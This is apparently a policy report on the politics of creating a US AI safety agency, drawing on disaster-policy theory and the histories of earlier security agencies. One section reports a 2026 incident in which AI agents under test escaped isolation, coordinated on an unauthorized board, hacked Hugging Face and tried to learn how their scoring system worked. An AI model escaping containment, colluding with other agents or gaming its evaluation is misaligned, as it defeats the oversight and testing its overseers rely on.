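Living through a disaster does not necessarily make people favor prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. People who had lived through a disaster did not consistently put more money into preparation than others did. Information about a proposed flood dam's cost and the damage it would prevent did change people's support for it.

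### Why risks without precedent are hardest to fund

Nobody can tell voters how much preparing for an AI catastrophe is worth, because none has happened and there is no record to estimate it from. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness for floods and storms because these strike hundreds of counties every year, and some counties are better prepared than others.

Suppose a new office costs $100 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. If the office lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 10,000, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year and breaks even. If it lowers the chance by one in 1,000, each dollar spent prevents $10 of expected damage, but at one in 100,000, each dollar prevents only 10 cents. Without past cases, an appropriator cannot tell which of these figures is closest, while officials running the program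 that would lose money to pay for the office can usually show what their program did last year.

Success would not settle the argument, because if no catastrophe happens, supporters can credit the office and opponents can say the danger was never real. People can have the same dispute about a flood wall during a dry decade, but a flood will eventually test the wall.

A kind of disaster that has never happened also has no survivors or bereaved relatives to lobby for prevention. Relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 pressed Congress and a reluctant White House to set up the commission that investigated the attacks. Advocates of an AI agency have to rely on predictions, which their opponents can dismiss as speculation, and on smaller incidents that may not resemble the disaster they fear.

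### The incidents of 2026

The most serious of these incidents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

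Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta. An AI agent also reportedly got into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The next day Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. He was acting as a policy entrepreneur. His bill to write CAISI into law had left committee a month earlier, and the attack gave him a vivid argument for passing it.

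Other responses followed over the next four months:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| July | Sponsors unveil the AI Kill Switch Act | Not law |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Not law |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | No new legal powers |
| 23 September | Sanders introduces the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law |
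| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| 10 November | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act | Not law |
| November | House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Informal group |

The attack did not cause everything on this list. Obernolte and Trahan had released an earlier draft of their proposals in June. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's ongoing investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The caucus is more clearly connected to such incidents. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened, which a federal agency might otherwise do.

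No statute had created a new agency by early December. That was less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon to call the response a failure. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which here would run until July 2028. Congress passed the National Security Act nearly two years after the end of the Second World War, and created the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after September 11.

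The attack fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it harmed a particular company and it showed that much worse was possible. But it caused no reported deaths and produced no pictures like those of oil-covered birds in Alaska, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. Several incidents in one year should have made the attack harder to dismiss as a fluke.

In Kingdon's terms, the attack strengthened the problem stream and the policy stream already had many proposals, but the politics stream was weak. Trump had rejected a new rulemaking body in March, and Republicans controlled both chambers. These conditions explain why Congress did not create a regulator after the attack, but they don't explain why the full House still did not vote on H.R. 9363. The bill had passed committee unanimously, its sponsor was in the majority party, and nothing in it contradicted the White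 House's framework.

The politics will improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but attention may have moved on by then. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood defenses as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra, who report both polls, see a real decline, though part of the difference arises because the first poll counted two priorities and the second only one.

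Washington's attention has already shifted once, in November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and chip exports to China took over much of the debate about technology. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises of investigations, and most of those from the last week of November concern Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The July attack could therefore return to the agenda, and a hearing with new evidence might even give proposals for an agency another push.

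### What voters said in November

The midterm elections seemed to show that voters want action on AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues report a similar result from an NBC exit poll, which is probably the same poll.

The question's wording makes the result hard to interpret. It combines two subjects, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about engineered viruses would give the same answer. It also groups "crucial" with "major", although a voter can have several major reasons but probably only one or two crucial ones. The answer also doesn't show what a voter wanted, since someone who voted for a candidate because a new data center would bring jobs could have called the issue a major factor too. Most of the candidates supported by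 the industry-funded group Leading the Future also won.

There is better evidence of what people want done about data centers. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them, by Crowell & Moring's count. A data center is a local problem that people can see and hear. It may raise their electricity bills, use their water or spoil the view, and a county or state can refuse to have it. A federal office that tests models for dangerous abilities would not solve these local problems. Even if a regulator banned a company's newest model, the company's data centers might keep running older ones.

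Congress can also respond to these complaints without creating an AI agency. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Among other things, the bill would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which already oversees interstate electricity transmission, to protect households from the energy costs of data centers. If the bill becomes law, many of the 56 percent may feel that Congress has listened to them.

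The two causes can still help each other. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development. Sanders tried to connect the two causes in his March bill to halt data center construction. People who first go to a meeting about a power line may come to distrust AI companies more generally, or they may lose interest once the company moves its project to another county.

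A poll could measure demand for an agency much better than this one did. Gilens and colleagues asked people what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention, then asked them to choose between prevention and relief, and reminded them that more spending might mean higher taxes. A similar poll on AI would first ask voters which dangers worried them, without suggesting any, and then ask whether they would accept higher taxes or slower access to new models in return for a safety agency. If a majority still wanted one, politicians would have a stronger reason to create it than the November figures give them.

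### Laws made in a hurry

Some supporters of an AI agency may hope that it is not created in response to a disaster, because laws made after a shock are often badly designed. Birkland (2009) describes the pressure on politicians to "do something" after a mass-casualty attack. The government failed to cope with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, even though it had rebuilt much of its emergency management system after September 11.

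Birkland's 2019 paper reports that Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and that many or most of its provisions had been on conservatives' wish list for years. It also reports that Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, but the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004, so the new department could not reflect its findings about what had gone wrong.

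Shocks can also lead lawmakers to prepare for a repeat of the last disaster. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the government may have paid too much attention to airline security after September 11 while neglecting floods. Lawmakers responding to the Hugging Face attack could make the same mistake by concentrating on agents that hack, as several current proposals do. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make the developers and operators of such agents liable for hacking incidents, and Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write security standards for organizations that use agents. Neither proposal would do much about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

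The best reply is that lawmakers can do most of the design work before a disaster. Congress used the Patriot Act's provisions because they were ready, and it would probably do the same with a carefully drafted AI bill. H.R. 9363 has already been through a committee, and the FRONTIER Act has been through several drafts, so Congress could start from either bill if it is still available when a worse incident occurs. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress had debated for years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, shows that such a law can be an improvement. It substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

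An expiry date can also force Congress to reconsider a law once the panic has passed, as H.R. 9363 would after five years. But this protection is limited, because Congress can simply renew the law. Several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made most of them permanent a few months later.

Waiting for a calmer time is also risky, because most bills fail when nobody is paying attention. Calm doesn't guarantee good design either. Congress was not responding to a national emergency when it gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission a slow procedure for writing standards.

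## How earlier national security agencies were created

Congress has created several security agencies despite obstacles similar to those an AI agency now faces. Between 1946 and 2019 it established the Atomic Energy Commission, the defense and intelligence organizations of the early Cold War, the Department of Homeland Security, the director of national intelligence and the Space Force. Each time, at least one powerful department resisted losing authority. In four of the five cases, the president changed his position before the law passed.

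### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and President Harry Truman signed the law creating the Atomic Energy Commission on 1 August 1946. Congress could start work on the law quickly because War Department lawyers had begun drafting a bill before the public knew the bomb existed.

The Army helped write the May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. It would have put nine part-time commissioners in charge of atomic research and let military officers serve among them. Congress and eventually Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power over nuclear technology, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman's budget director also warned him that presidents would have little control over the commissioners.

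Some of the strongest opposition came from scientists who had built the bomb. Many of those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought researchers should exchange information freely again now that the war was over, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant there. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the dispute turned scientists into political activists. Members of Congress listened to them partly because hardly anyone else understood the weapon.

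On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute bill that would create a full-time civilian commission. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb program, opposed it. He thought its security rules were weak and objected to giving civilians custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He also preferred part-time commissioners because he expected more eminent people to accept the job.

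The Army lost the argument over civilian control but won concessions. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had obtained atomic secrets in Canada. Senators then added a military committee that could appeal the commission's decisions, and replaced McMahon's provisions for sharing scientific information with strict secrecy. Under the new rules, the United States stopped sharing most nuclear research even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

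### The National Security Act

General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, proposed a single department for all the armed forces in November 1943. President Truman asked Congress for one in December 1945. The Navy feared that a unified department would give its aircraft to a new air force and shrink the Marine Corps. A unification bill passed the Senate's military affairs committee in 1946 but stalled in its naval affairs committee, where the Navy had supporters.

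Navy Secretary James Forrestal had his own plan. He had commissioned a study by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, who recommended keeping the services separate and coordinating them through new councils. The Army and Navy agreed on a compromise in January 1947. That month Congress also merged its military and naval committees, so the Navy no longer had a Senate committee to itself. Truman signed the National Security Act in July.

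The act created a secretary of defense but kept the Army and Navy as separate departments and added one for the Air Force. The secretary had only general authority over them and a very small staff. The organization was not a department at first, and the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) notes that its original name was the National Military Establishment. Forrestal, who had helped keep the secretary's position weak, became the first secretary. He soon asked for more power, and Congress strengthened the office in 1949.

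The same act created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Truman had set up its predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, by presidential directive in January 1946. The group had no budget of its own and depended on the State, War and Navy departments for money and staff. A wartime law also generally barred agencies created by presidential order from spending money for more than a year unless Congress specifically funded them.

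The 1947 act gave the CIA a firmer legal basis but described its duties only briefly, because the White House didn't want a dispute over intelligence to endanger the agreement between the armed services. The departments kept their own intelligence offices. Congress also denied the CIA police powers or any role in internal security, which reassured both the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and people who feared a secret police force.

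### Why security agencies can start out weak

In *Flawed by Design* (2000), the political scientist Amy Zegart asked why the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council were "handicapped from birth". She partly blames features of American democracy that people usually admire, including frequent elections, the separation of powers, majority rule and political compromise, all of which limit a president's ability to design an agency well.

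Terry Moe attributed the flaws of domestic agencies mainly to bargaining among interest groups and members of Congress. Zegart thinks security agencies need a different explanation. Few outside groups care how the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote, and a senator gains little at home by improving their procedures. But the departments that would lose power to a new agency care a great deal, and they have expert staff and allies in Congress, while the president has many other things to do. So a president who wants a new security agency will often compromise with the departments rather than fight them over every detail.

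Such a settlement can make an agency less effective, as it did with the Joint Chiefs. The heads of the services were supposed to give the president joint military advice, but each also had to protect his own service. They usually negotiated until everyone agreed, so the advice was often vague. Congress added a chairman in 1949 but did not make the chairman the president's principal military adviser until 1986.

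Zegart finds that only the National Security Council overcame its early handicaps, because presidents used loopholes in the 1947 act to make its staff much more useful. She argues that the CIA's analysis branch never recovered from its origins. That is hard to prove, since a better-designed agency would also have made mistakes, and no such agency exists to compare with the CIA. The history of the defense secretary's office is more encouraging than that of the Joint Chiefs. Congress corrected some of the office's worst weaknesses within two years, partly because the first secretary had experienced them.

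An AI regulator would face the opponents in both theories. AI companies would bargain over its powers, as Moe would expect, while departments such as Commerce and Defense protected their own powers. A testing office that cannot regulate would meet less resistance from companies, but it could still end up dependent on others for what it needs most, as the Central Intelligence Group was.

### The Department of Homeland Security

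The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defense Secretary William Cohen had chartered the commission in 1998 under two former senators, Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. Its members included Newt Gingrich, the former Republican House speaker, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, its task was the most comprehensive government-sponsored review of national security since the National Security Act of 1947.

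In January 2001, the commission recommended merging the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for a new agency in March, according to Government Executive (2002). Hart, Rudman and Hamilton testified to senators on 3 April at a hearing published as *Homeland Defense* (2001). In May, President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a separate review of domestic preparedness. Congress did not act on the bill before the attacks.

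Even after the attacks, Bush did not immediately support a department. On 8 October he created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House and put Tom Ridge, then governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Three days later Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill for a full department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main difference was that the secretary in Lieberman's bill would run homeland security programs, while Ridge could only coordinate programs that other people ran.

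Ridge soon met the limits of this role. Cabinet secretaries resisted his idea of combining the border agencies. He also followed the tradition that presidential advisers do not testify to Congress about their work, which angered its members. Lieberman's Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs continued to consider the alternative, a department established by law. *Legislation to Establish a Department of National Homeland Security* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2002) contains its hearing of 11 April, eight weeks before Bush came to support such a department.

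On 6 June 2002, Bush asked Congress to create the Department of Homeland Security, after what the Congressional Research Service called "substantial congressional entreatment". The timing helped him because his speech competed for attention with that day's testimony by Coleen Rowley, an FBI lawyer, who told senators how the bureau had mishandled warnings before the 11 September attacks. A handful of White House aides had drafted the plan in secret, and most cabinet secretaries learned of it too late to organize against it.

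Frank Hoffman, a former Hart-Rudman commission staffer, told Government Executive that Bush's plan was "an almost complete endorsement" of the commission's work. Hart and Rudman appeared before senators with Ridge on 20 June, and the hearing record, *President Bush's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security* (2002), includes the president's bill and excerpts from the commission's report.

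House leaders kept committees from stopping the bill by letting each standing committee suggest changes to the parts in its jurisdiction, then having a temporary committee under Majority Leader Dick Armey produce the version for the floor. The House passed it on 26 July, seven weeks after Bush's announcement.

The Senate took longer, mainly because of a dispute over the rights of the department's employees. Bush wanted more freedom to hire, dismiss and reassign them. PBS (2002) reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell and Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill supported this "flexibility" at one of Armey's hearings. *H.R. 5005, the Homeland Security Act of 2002, Day 1* (House Select Committee on Homeland Security, 2002) lists the leaders of two federal employee unions as witnesses before the same panel. Unions feared that managers would use the new freedom to weaken collective bargaining.

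Republicans made the dispute an election issue and attacked Senator Max Cleland, a Georgia Democrat, over his votes on the bill. Cleland lost his seat, and Democrats lost their Senate majority. A compromise passed both chambers within two weeks of the election, and Bush signed it on 25 November. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he largely got what he wanted.

Democrats who settled in November 2002 expected to be weaker in January. In December 2026, after winning the election, they expect to be stronger in January, so they have a reason to wait.

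The new department combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees, but Bush's plan left out the FBI and the CIA, the two agencies whose failures had received the most attention. The plan also proposed no changes to congressional committees. The Heritage Foundation's *Principles for Creating an Effective Dept of Homeland Security* urged Congress to reorganize its committees because it had spread homeland security among about 100 federal entities. In July 2004 the commission investigating the attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. The House made its homeland security committee permanent the next year, but other committees kept much of their authority, and later counts of the committees and subcommittees overseeing the department exceeded 100.

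### The director of national intelligence

The CIA's director was also supposed to lead the other intelligence agencies, but the Defense Department controlled about 80 percent of the intelligence budget. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then a White House budget official, suggested a separate director of national intelligence as one solution. Congressional intelligence leaders proposed similar reforms in 1992, without success.

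The commission on the 2001 attacks recommended such a director on 22 July 2004, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Bush's opponent, John Kerry, promptly endorsed its recommendations. On 2 August, Bush accepted the idea of a director but not the strong budget powers the commission wanted. He accepted those in September, and the Senate then passed a bill 96 to 2.

The Defense Department's allies in the House were harder to persuade. Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said commanders might lose quick access to satellite intelligence if the new director controlled the agencies that supplied it. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had written to Hunter to support keeping the Pentagon's role in the agencies' budgets. House leaders declined to hold a vote on the bill in November, even though a president from their own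 party wanted it.

Bush and the bill's sponsors won enough support by adding a clause that protects the legal responsibilities of department heads. Bush signed the law on 17 December. Congress also protected the departments by limiting how much money the director could move. The director could generally take no more than $150 million a year from an agency, and less than 5 percent of its budget, unless the agency's department agreed.

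Jay Clayton now holds that office. Financial Express notes that he oversees the National Intelligence Program and coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. He doesn't command most of them. His experience as director may help him chair the Super Intelligence Force, where he also has to persuade officials who run their own departments.

### The Space Force

Congress created the Space Force without a disaster to prompt it. In January 2001, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld suggested that the Air Force might eventually need a separate corps for space. In 2017, Representatives Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, added a Space Corps to the House's annual defense bill. They argued that the Air Force neglected satellites in favor of aircraft.

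Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said the proposed Space Corps would add cost and bureaucracy. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis also opposed it, and the White House called it premature. The Senate rejected the proposal, and the final defense law left it out.

Trump began promoting a Space Force in March 2018. He said he had not been serious when he first mentioned it but then decided it was a great idea. That June he ordered the Pentagon to start planning, and its leaders dropped their public opposition. A president cannot create a branch of the armed forces alone, so Trump needed Congress. In December 2019 he accepted a defense bill that created the Space Force and gave federal employees 12 weeks of paid parental leave, which Democrats wanted.

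Trump had asked for a Space Force "separate but equal" to the Air Force, but Congress put it inside the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy, and authorized no additional military posts. The Space Force began with about 16,000 people from an existing Air Force command and $40 million for operations in its first year.

### What the five laws have in common

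In four of the cases, the first proposal came between a few weeks and about 30 years before the event that drew attention to the problem. The table therefore shows the number of months from that event to the law.

| Body | Trigger | First proposal | Law | Months from trigger to law | Main opponent | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, August 1945 | War Department draft, mid-1945 | August 1946 | 12 | Army | Military right of appeal and strict secrecy |
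| National Military Establishment and CIA | End of the war, September 1945 | Marshall's plan, November 1943 | July 1947 | 23 | Navy | Separate service departments and a weak defense secretary |
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of September 2001 | Hart-Rudman report, January 2001 | November 2002 | 14 | White House until June 2002, then employee unions | FBI and CIA stayed outside |
| Director of national intelligence | Attacks of September 2001 | Schlesinger's review, March 1971 | December 2004 | 39 | Defense Department | Department heads kept their legal responsibilities |
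| Space Force | None | Rumsfeld commission, January 2001 | December 2019 | Not applicable | Air Force | Remained inside the Department of the Air Force |

In every case someone had prepared a plan before Congress was ready to act, though Congress did not always adopt it. McMahon replaced the Army's draft with something quite different, but the draft gave Congress a bill to debate within two months of the war's end. Prepared plans for AI legislation already exist.

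A change in the president's position mattered more than a new plan. Truman abandoned the May-Johnson bill, Bush reversed his position on the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence, and Trump adopted an idea that his own administration had opposed. Only the unification of the armed forces had the president's support from the start of the congressional fight, and Truman had to accept most of the Navy's terms.

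Bush switched from opposition to support when he risked losing control of an issue. In 2002 a Democratic committee chairman was advancing a rival bill, and in 2004 his election opponent had endorsed the commission's recommendations. From January, Democratic chairs could put similar pressure on Trump by advancing AI bills. But Bush shaped the Homeland Security law once he supported it, and Trump might likewise demand an AI agency whose staff he could easily dismiss.

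Of the five measures, only the one creating the Space Force became law as part of a must-pass bill. The other four passed as separate bills because the president and congressional leaders eventually used their influence to support them. Must-pass bills were therefore less important than many in Washington assume. They are probably most useful to a proposal that has some support but is not a priority, such as H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law.

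All five laws included concessions to the institutions that had resisted them. Some did little harm, such as placing the Space Force inside the Air Force's department, where it can still operate satellites. But an intelligence director will find it harder to direct the agencies with limited control over their budgets. Similarly, an AI agency could function in a poorly suited department, but not if it had to promise never to act against a developer's wishes.

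### From coordinator to department

The Office of Homeland Security is a precedent for Trump's Super Intelligence Force, because Bush also began with a White House coordinator and ended with a department. RAND's *Organizing for Homeland Security* explains that Bush drew on earlier coordinating bodies, including the National Security Council, and that Congress mostly focused on protecting its own legal and budget powers.

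Ridge had a stronger position than Clayton does. He ran an office within the Executive Office of the President, held cabinet rank and reported directly to Bush, according to *Homeland Security* (Relyea, 2002). Homeland security was also his only job, while Clayton and his three vice chairs have other full-time jobs. Besides coordinating agencies, the force will reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

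Trump's first announcement suggested a larger body than the task force he announced two weeks later. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, as Pantazi (2026) reported in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modeled on Space Force*. The Indian Express article *Trump wants an 'AI force'. What does that actually mean?* pointed out that the Space Force has a clear legal basis, budget process and command structure, while Trump had specified none of these for the new body.

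Departments have nevertheless begun to organize around Clayton's group. The Justice Department's own AI task force will be the department's main point of contact with the group, according to Bracewell. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". These connections could make it easier to transfer the group's work to a permanent agency, which the group's charter allows, but could also make a new agency seem unnecessary.

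The Office of Homeland Security led to a department partly because it disappointed people. Ridge was responsible for an urgent problem but lacked authority over the agencies that had to solve it, and Congress could not easily question him. Congress is less likely to have that complaint about Clayton, because the Senate confirmed him and intelligence directors regularly testify.

Other coordinators have lasted for decades without becoming departments. Congress created a White House drug policy office in 1988, and its director still has to persuade the agencies that enforce drug laws and treat addiction. Presidents have also announced bodies that were never created. In his first term, Trump said after meeting Vladimir Putin that the United States and Russia would form a joint cyber force, but his aides quietly dropped the idea, according to The Business Times' *Trump proposes 'AI Force' amid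 rogue-agent fears but rejects new regulations*.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission began regulating private companies only after 1954. A 1946 law had made the government the owner of nuclear material and the plants that produced it, so the commission mostly supervised its own contractors. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants.

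These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers warned that nobody yet knew enough about the design to be confident of its safety. The commission approved construction anyway, partly because it wanted private companies to develop advanced reactors. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was hurt.

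In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission separated the staff who regulated reactors from those who promoted them, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both, and critics were not satisfied. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission had failed to apply a new environmental law properly when licensing reactors. In 1972, at hearings on emergency cooling systems, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the safety rules and that superiors had discouraged them from saying so.

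President Richard Nixon proposed dividing the Atomic Energy Commission in June 1973, as part of a plan to expand energy research. The Arab oil embargo that October made the research urgent. In October 1974 his successor, Gerald Ford, signed a law that gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and put research and weapons production in a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Congress wanted an independent regulator partly out of concern about safety, and the energy crisis helps explain why it acted when it did.

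The division did not immediately change the regulators' attitudes, since most of them had come from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old commission's philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. A new agency that recruited mainly from CAISI and AI companies could inherit their assumptions in the same way.

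This history is most relevant to proposals to give the Commerce Department emergency powers over AI models. Congress could require two separate staffs within the department, as the Atomic Energy Commission had from 1961, but both would still answer to the same secretary.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

All five measures became law, so they cannot show how often such proposals succeed. Advance planning and a willingness to compromise may be just as common among proposals that failed. But several of the five had failed earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Thornberry's plan made no progress before the attacks of 2001, and the Space Corps failed in 2017 while the White House opposed it. The basic ideas changed much less than the political conditions, which supports the view that good drafting is rarely enough without a shock or a president's help.

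Most of the new bodies also began with people, equipment and money that the government already had. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited laboratories and factories from the wartime bomb program, and the Department of Homeland Security took over whole agencies. An AI regulator could take over CAISI, but it would have to build most of its capacity to license and inspect companies.

The opponents in these five cases were also different, mostly military services, departments and public employees. A president can order a general to stop publicly opposing a bill, as happened in effect with the Space Force, even if the general's allies in Congress continue to oppose it, but has no such power over lobbying by OpenAI or Meta. The Atomic Energy Commission is the closest of these cases to regulation of a private industry, and in 1946 there was no commercial nuclear industry to resist it.

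The threats that led to earlier agencies also came mainly from abroad or concerned military power, which made it easier for members of both parties to support a stronger government. AI fits this pattern only partly. A Chinese cyberattack that used AI would look like a traditional security threat, but an American company's AI agents escaping from a test would look more like an industrial accident. Lawmakers who would spend freely to counter the cyberattack might see the escape as a matter for regulation and divide along party lines.

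H.R. 9363 therefore fits the precedents better than the Sanders-Casar bill does, because it builds on an existing office and imposes no duties on companies. But there is no public sign that Trump has asked Congress to pass it.

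## Catastrophe offices that were created and then weakened

After a president signs a new office into law, the next president can leave its posts empty and the next Congress can cut its budget. Both have happened to offices that Congress created to prepare for disasters or to advise it on new technology. In at least two cases, the danger was in the news at the time.

### A pandemic office without staff

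Barack Obama set up a global health security directorate on the National Security Council staff after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it into other directorates. Neither change required Congress's approval. In December 2022, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress passed a law creating a similar White House team, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The White House (2023) called the office permanent when Biden set it up the following July.

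The statute protects the office less than the word "permanent" suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics, sits on the National Security Council and coordinates the departments that would respond to an outbreak. The president appoints the director without a Senate vote. The law requires a director but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. The director may hire up to 25 employees, with no minimum, and this section does not authorize a specific sum to pay them.

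Accounts of the office's size differ, perhaps because some count staff on loan from other agencies. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the peak at 15 employees in 2024. TIME counted 18 in January 2025 and reported that more than half would leave by Inauguration Day. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, recalls more than 20 at its height and says the Trump administration inherited six, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Many White House staff leave when a new president arrives, so the administration could empty the office by not replacing them.

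It is not clear whether the office had a director in 2025. According to NOTUS, Trump appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead it. The office's former leader says Parker only ever ran the biosecurity team at the National Security Council. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left that team empty too.

The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, but some of the work has suffered. In 2025 Trump restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave his science office at most 180 days to issue new guidelines. About a year later the guidelines had not appeared, and a former official blamed turnover among the people responsible. The statute also requires a report to Congress every two years on biological threats and the government's readiness for them. The second report was due on 29 June 2026, but the pandemic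 office had nobody to write it at that time.

In early July 2026 the administration sent one official to the office, Sara Brenner, on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services. She was there to help with several outbreaks, including an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. A former White House official told NOTUS that the office could not work with only one person.

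Brenner may soon leave the office. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director in November. At the end of that month, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chose her as acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). If she gives up her White House post and nobody replaces her, the office will be empty again.

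Neither a shortage of money nor a lack of disasters explains this. Twenty-five salaries are a trivial part of the White House budget, and the office lost its last staff while bird flu was spreading among American cattle and the country had a record measles outbreak.

### A committee that became a report

Congress passed a broader catastrophe law in the same month it created the pandemic office. In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had proposed a standing committee of federal agencies on global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could set back human civilization. Their Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law as part of the annual defense bill, but without the committee.

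The act kept only duties for the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They must assess the risks every ten years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to existing federal emergency plans, and then test the strategy. The act did not make this work anyone's full-time job, and Portman, its main Republican sponsor, retired in January 2023.

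RAND carried out the first assessment for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. It concludes that human activity has been increasing the overall risk and will probably keep doing so over the next decade, while the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is fairly constant. The researchers were especially uncertain about AI, which they thought could make several other dangers worse.

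An assessment can persuade officials to act only if someone brings it to their attention. A standing committee could have asked each department every year what it had done about RAND's findings. Under the act as passed, the next assessment is due in the 2030s. The emergency plans may have improved in the meantime, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because departments often keep such plans to themselves.

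### Two Homeland Security agencies

The Department of Homeland Security set up its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017 by merging its nuclear detection office with most of its health affairs office. Congress wrote the office into law a year later, but only for five years, the same period that H.R. 9363 would give CAISI. Congress did not agree on a lasting renewal by the December 2023 deadline, and the office continued under temporary extensions.

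Its budget of about $400 million a year paid for radiation detectors at ports and in large cities, among other things. It also ran BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack. Critics had good reason to question BioWatch, because workers had to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory, and results could take up to 36 hours.

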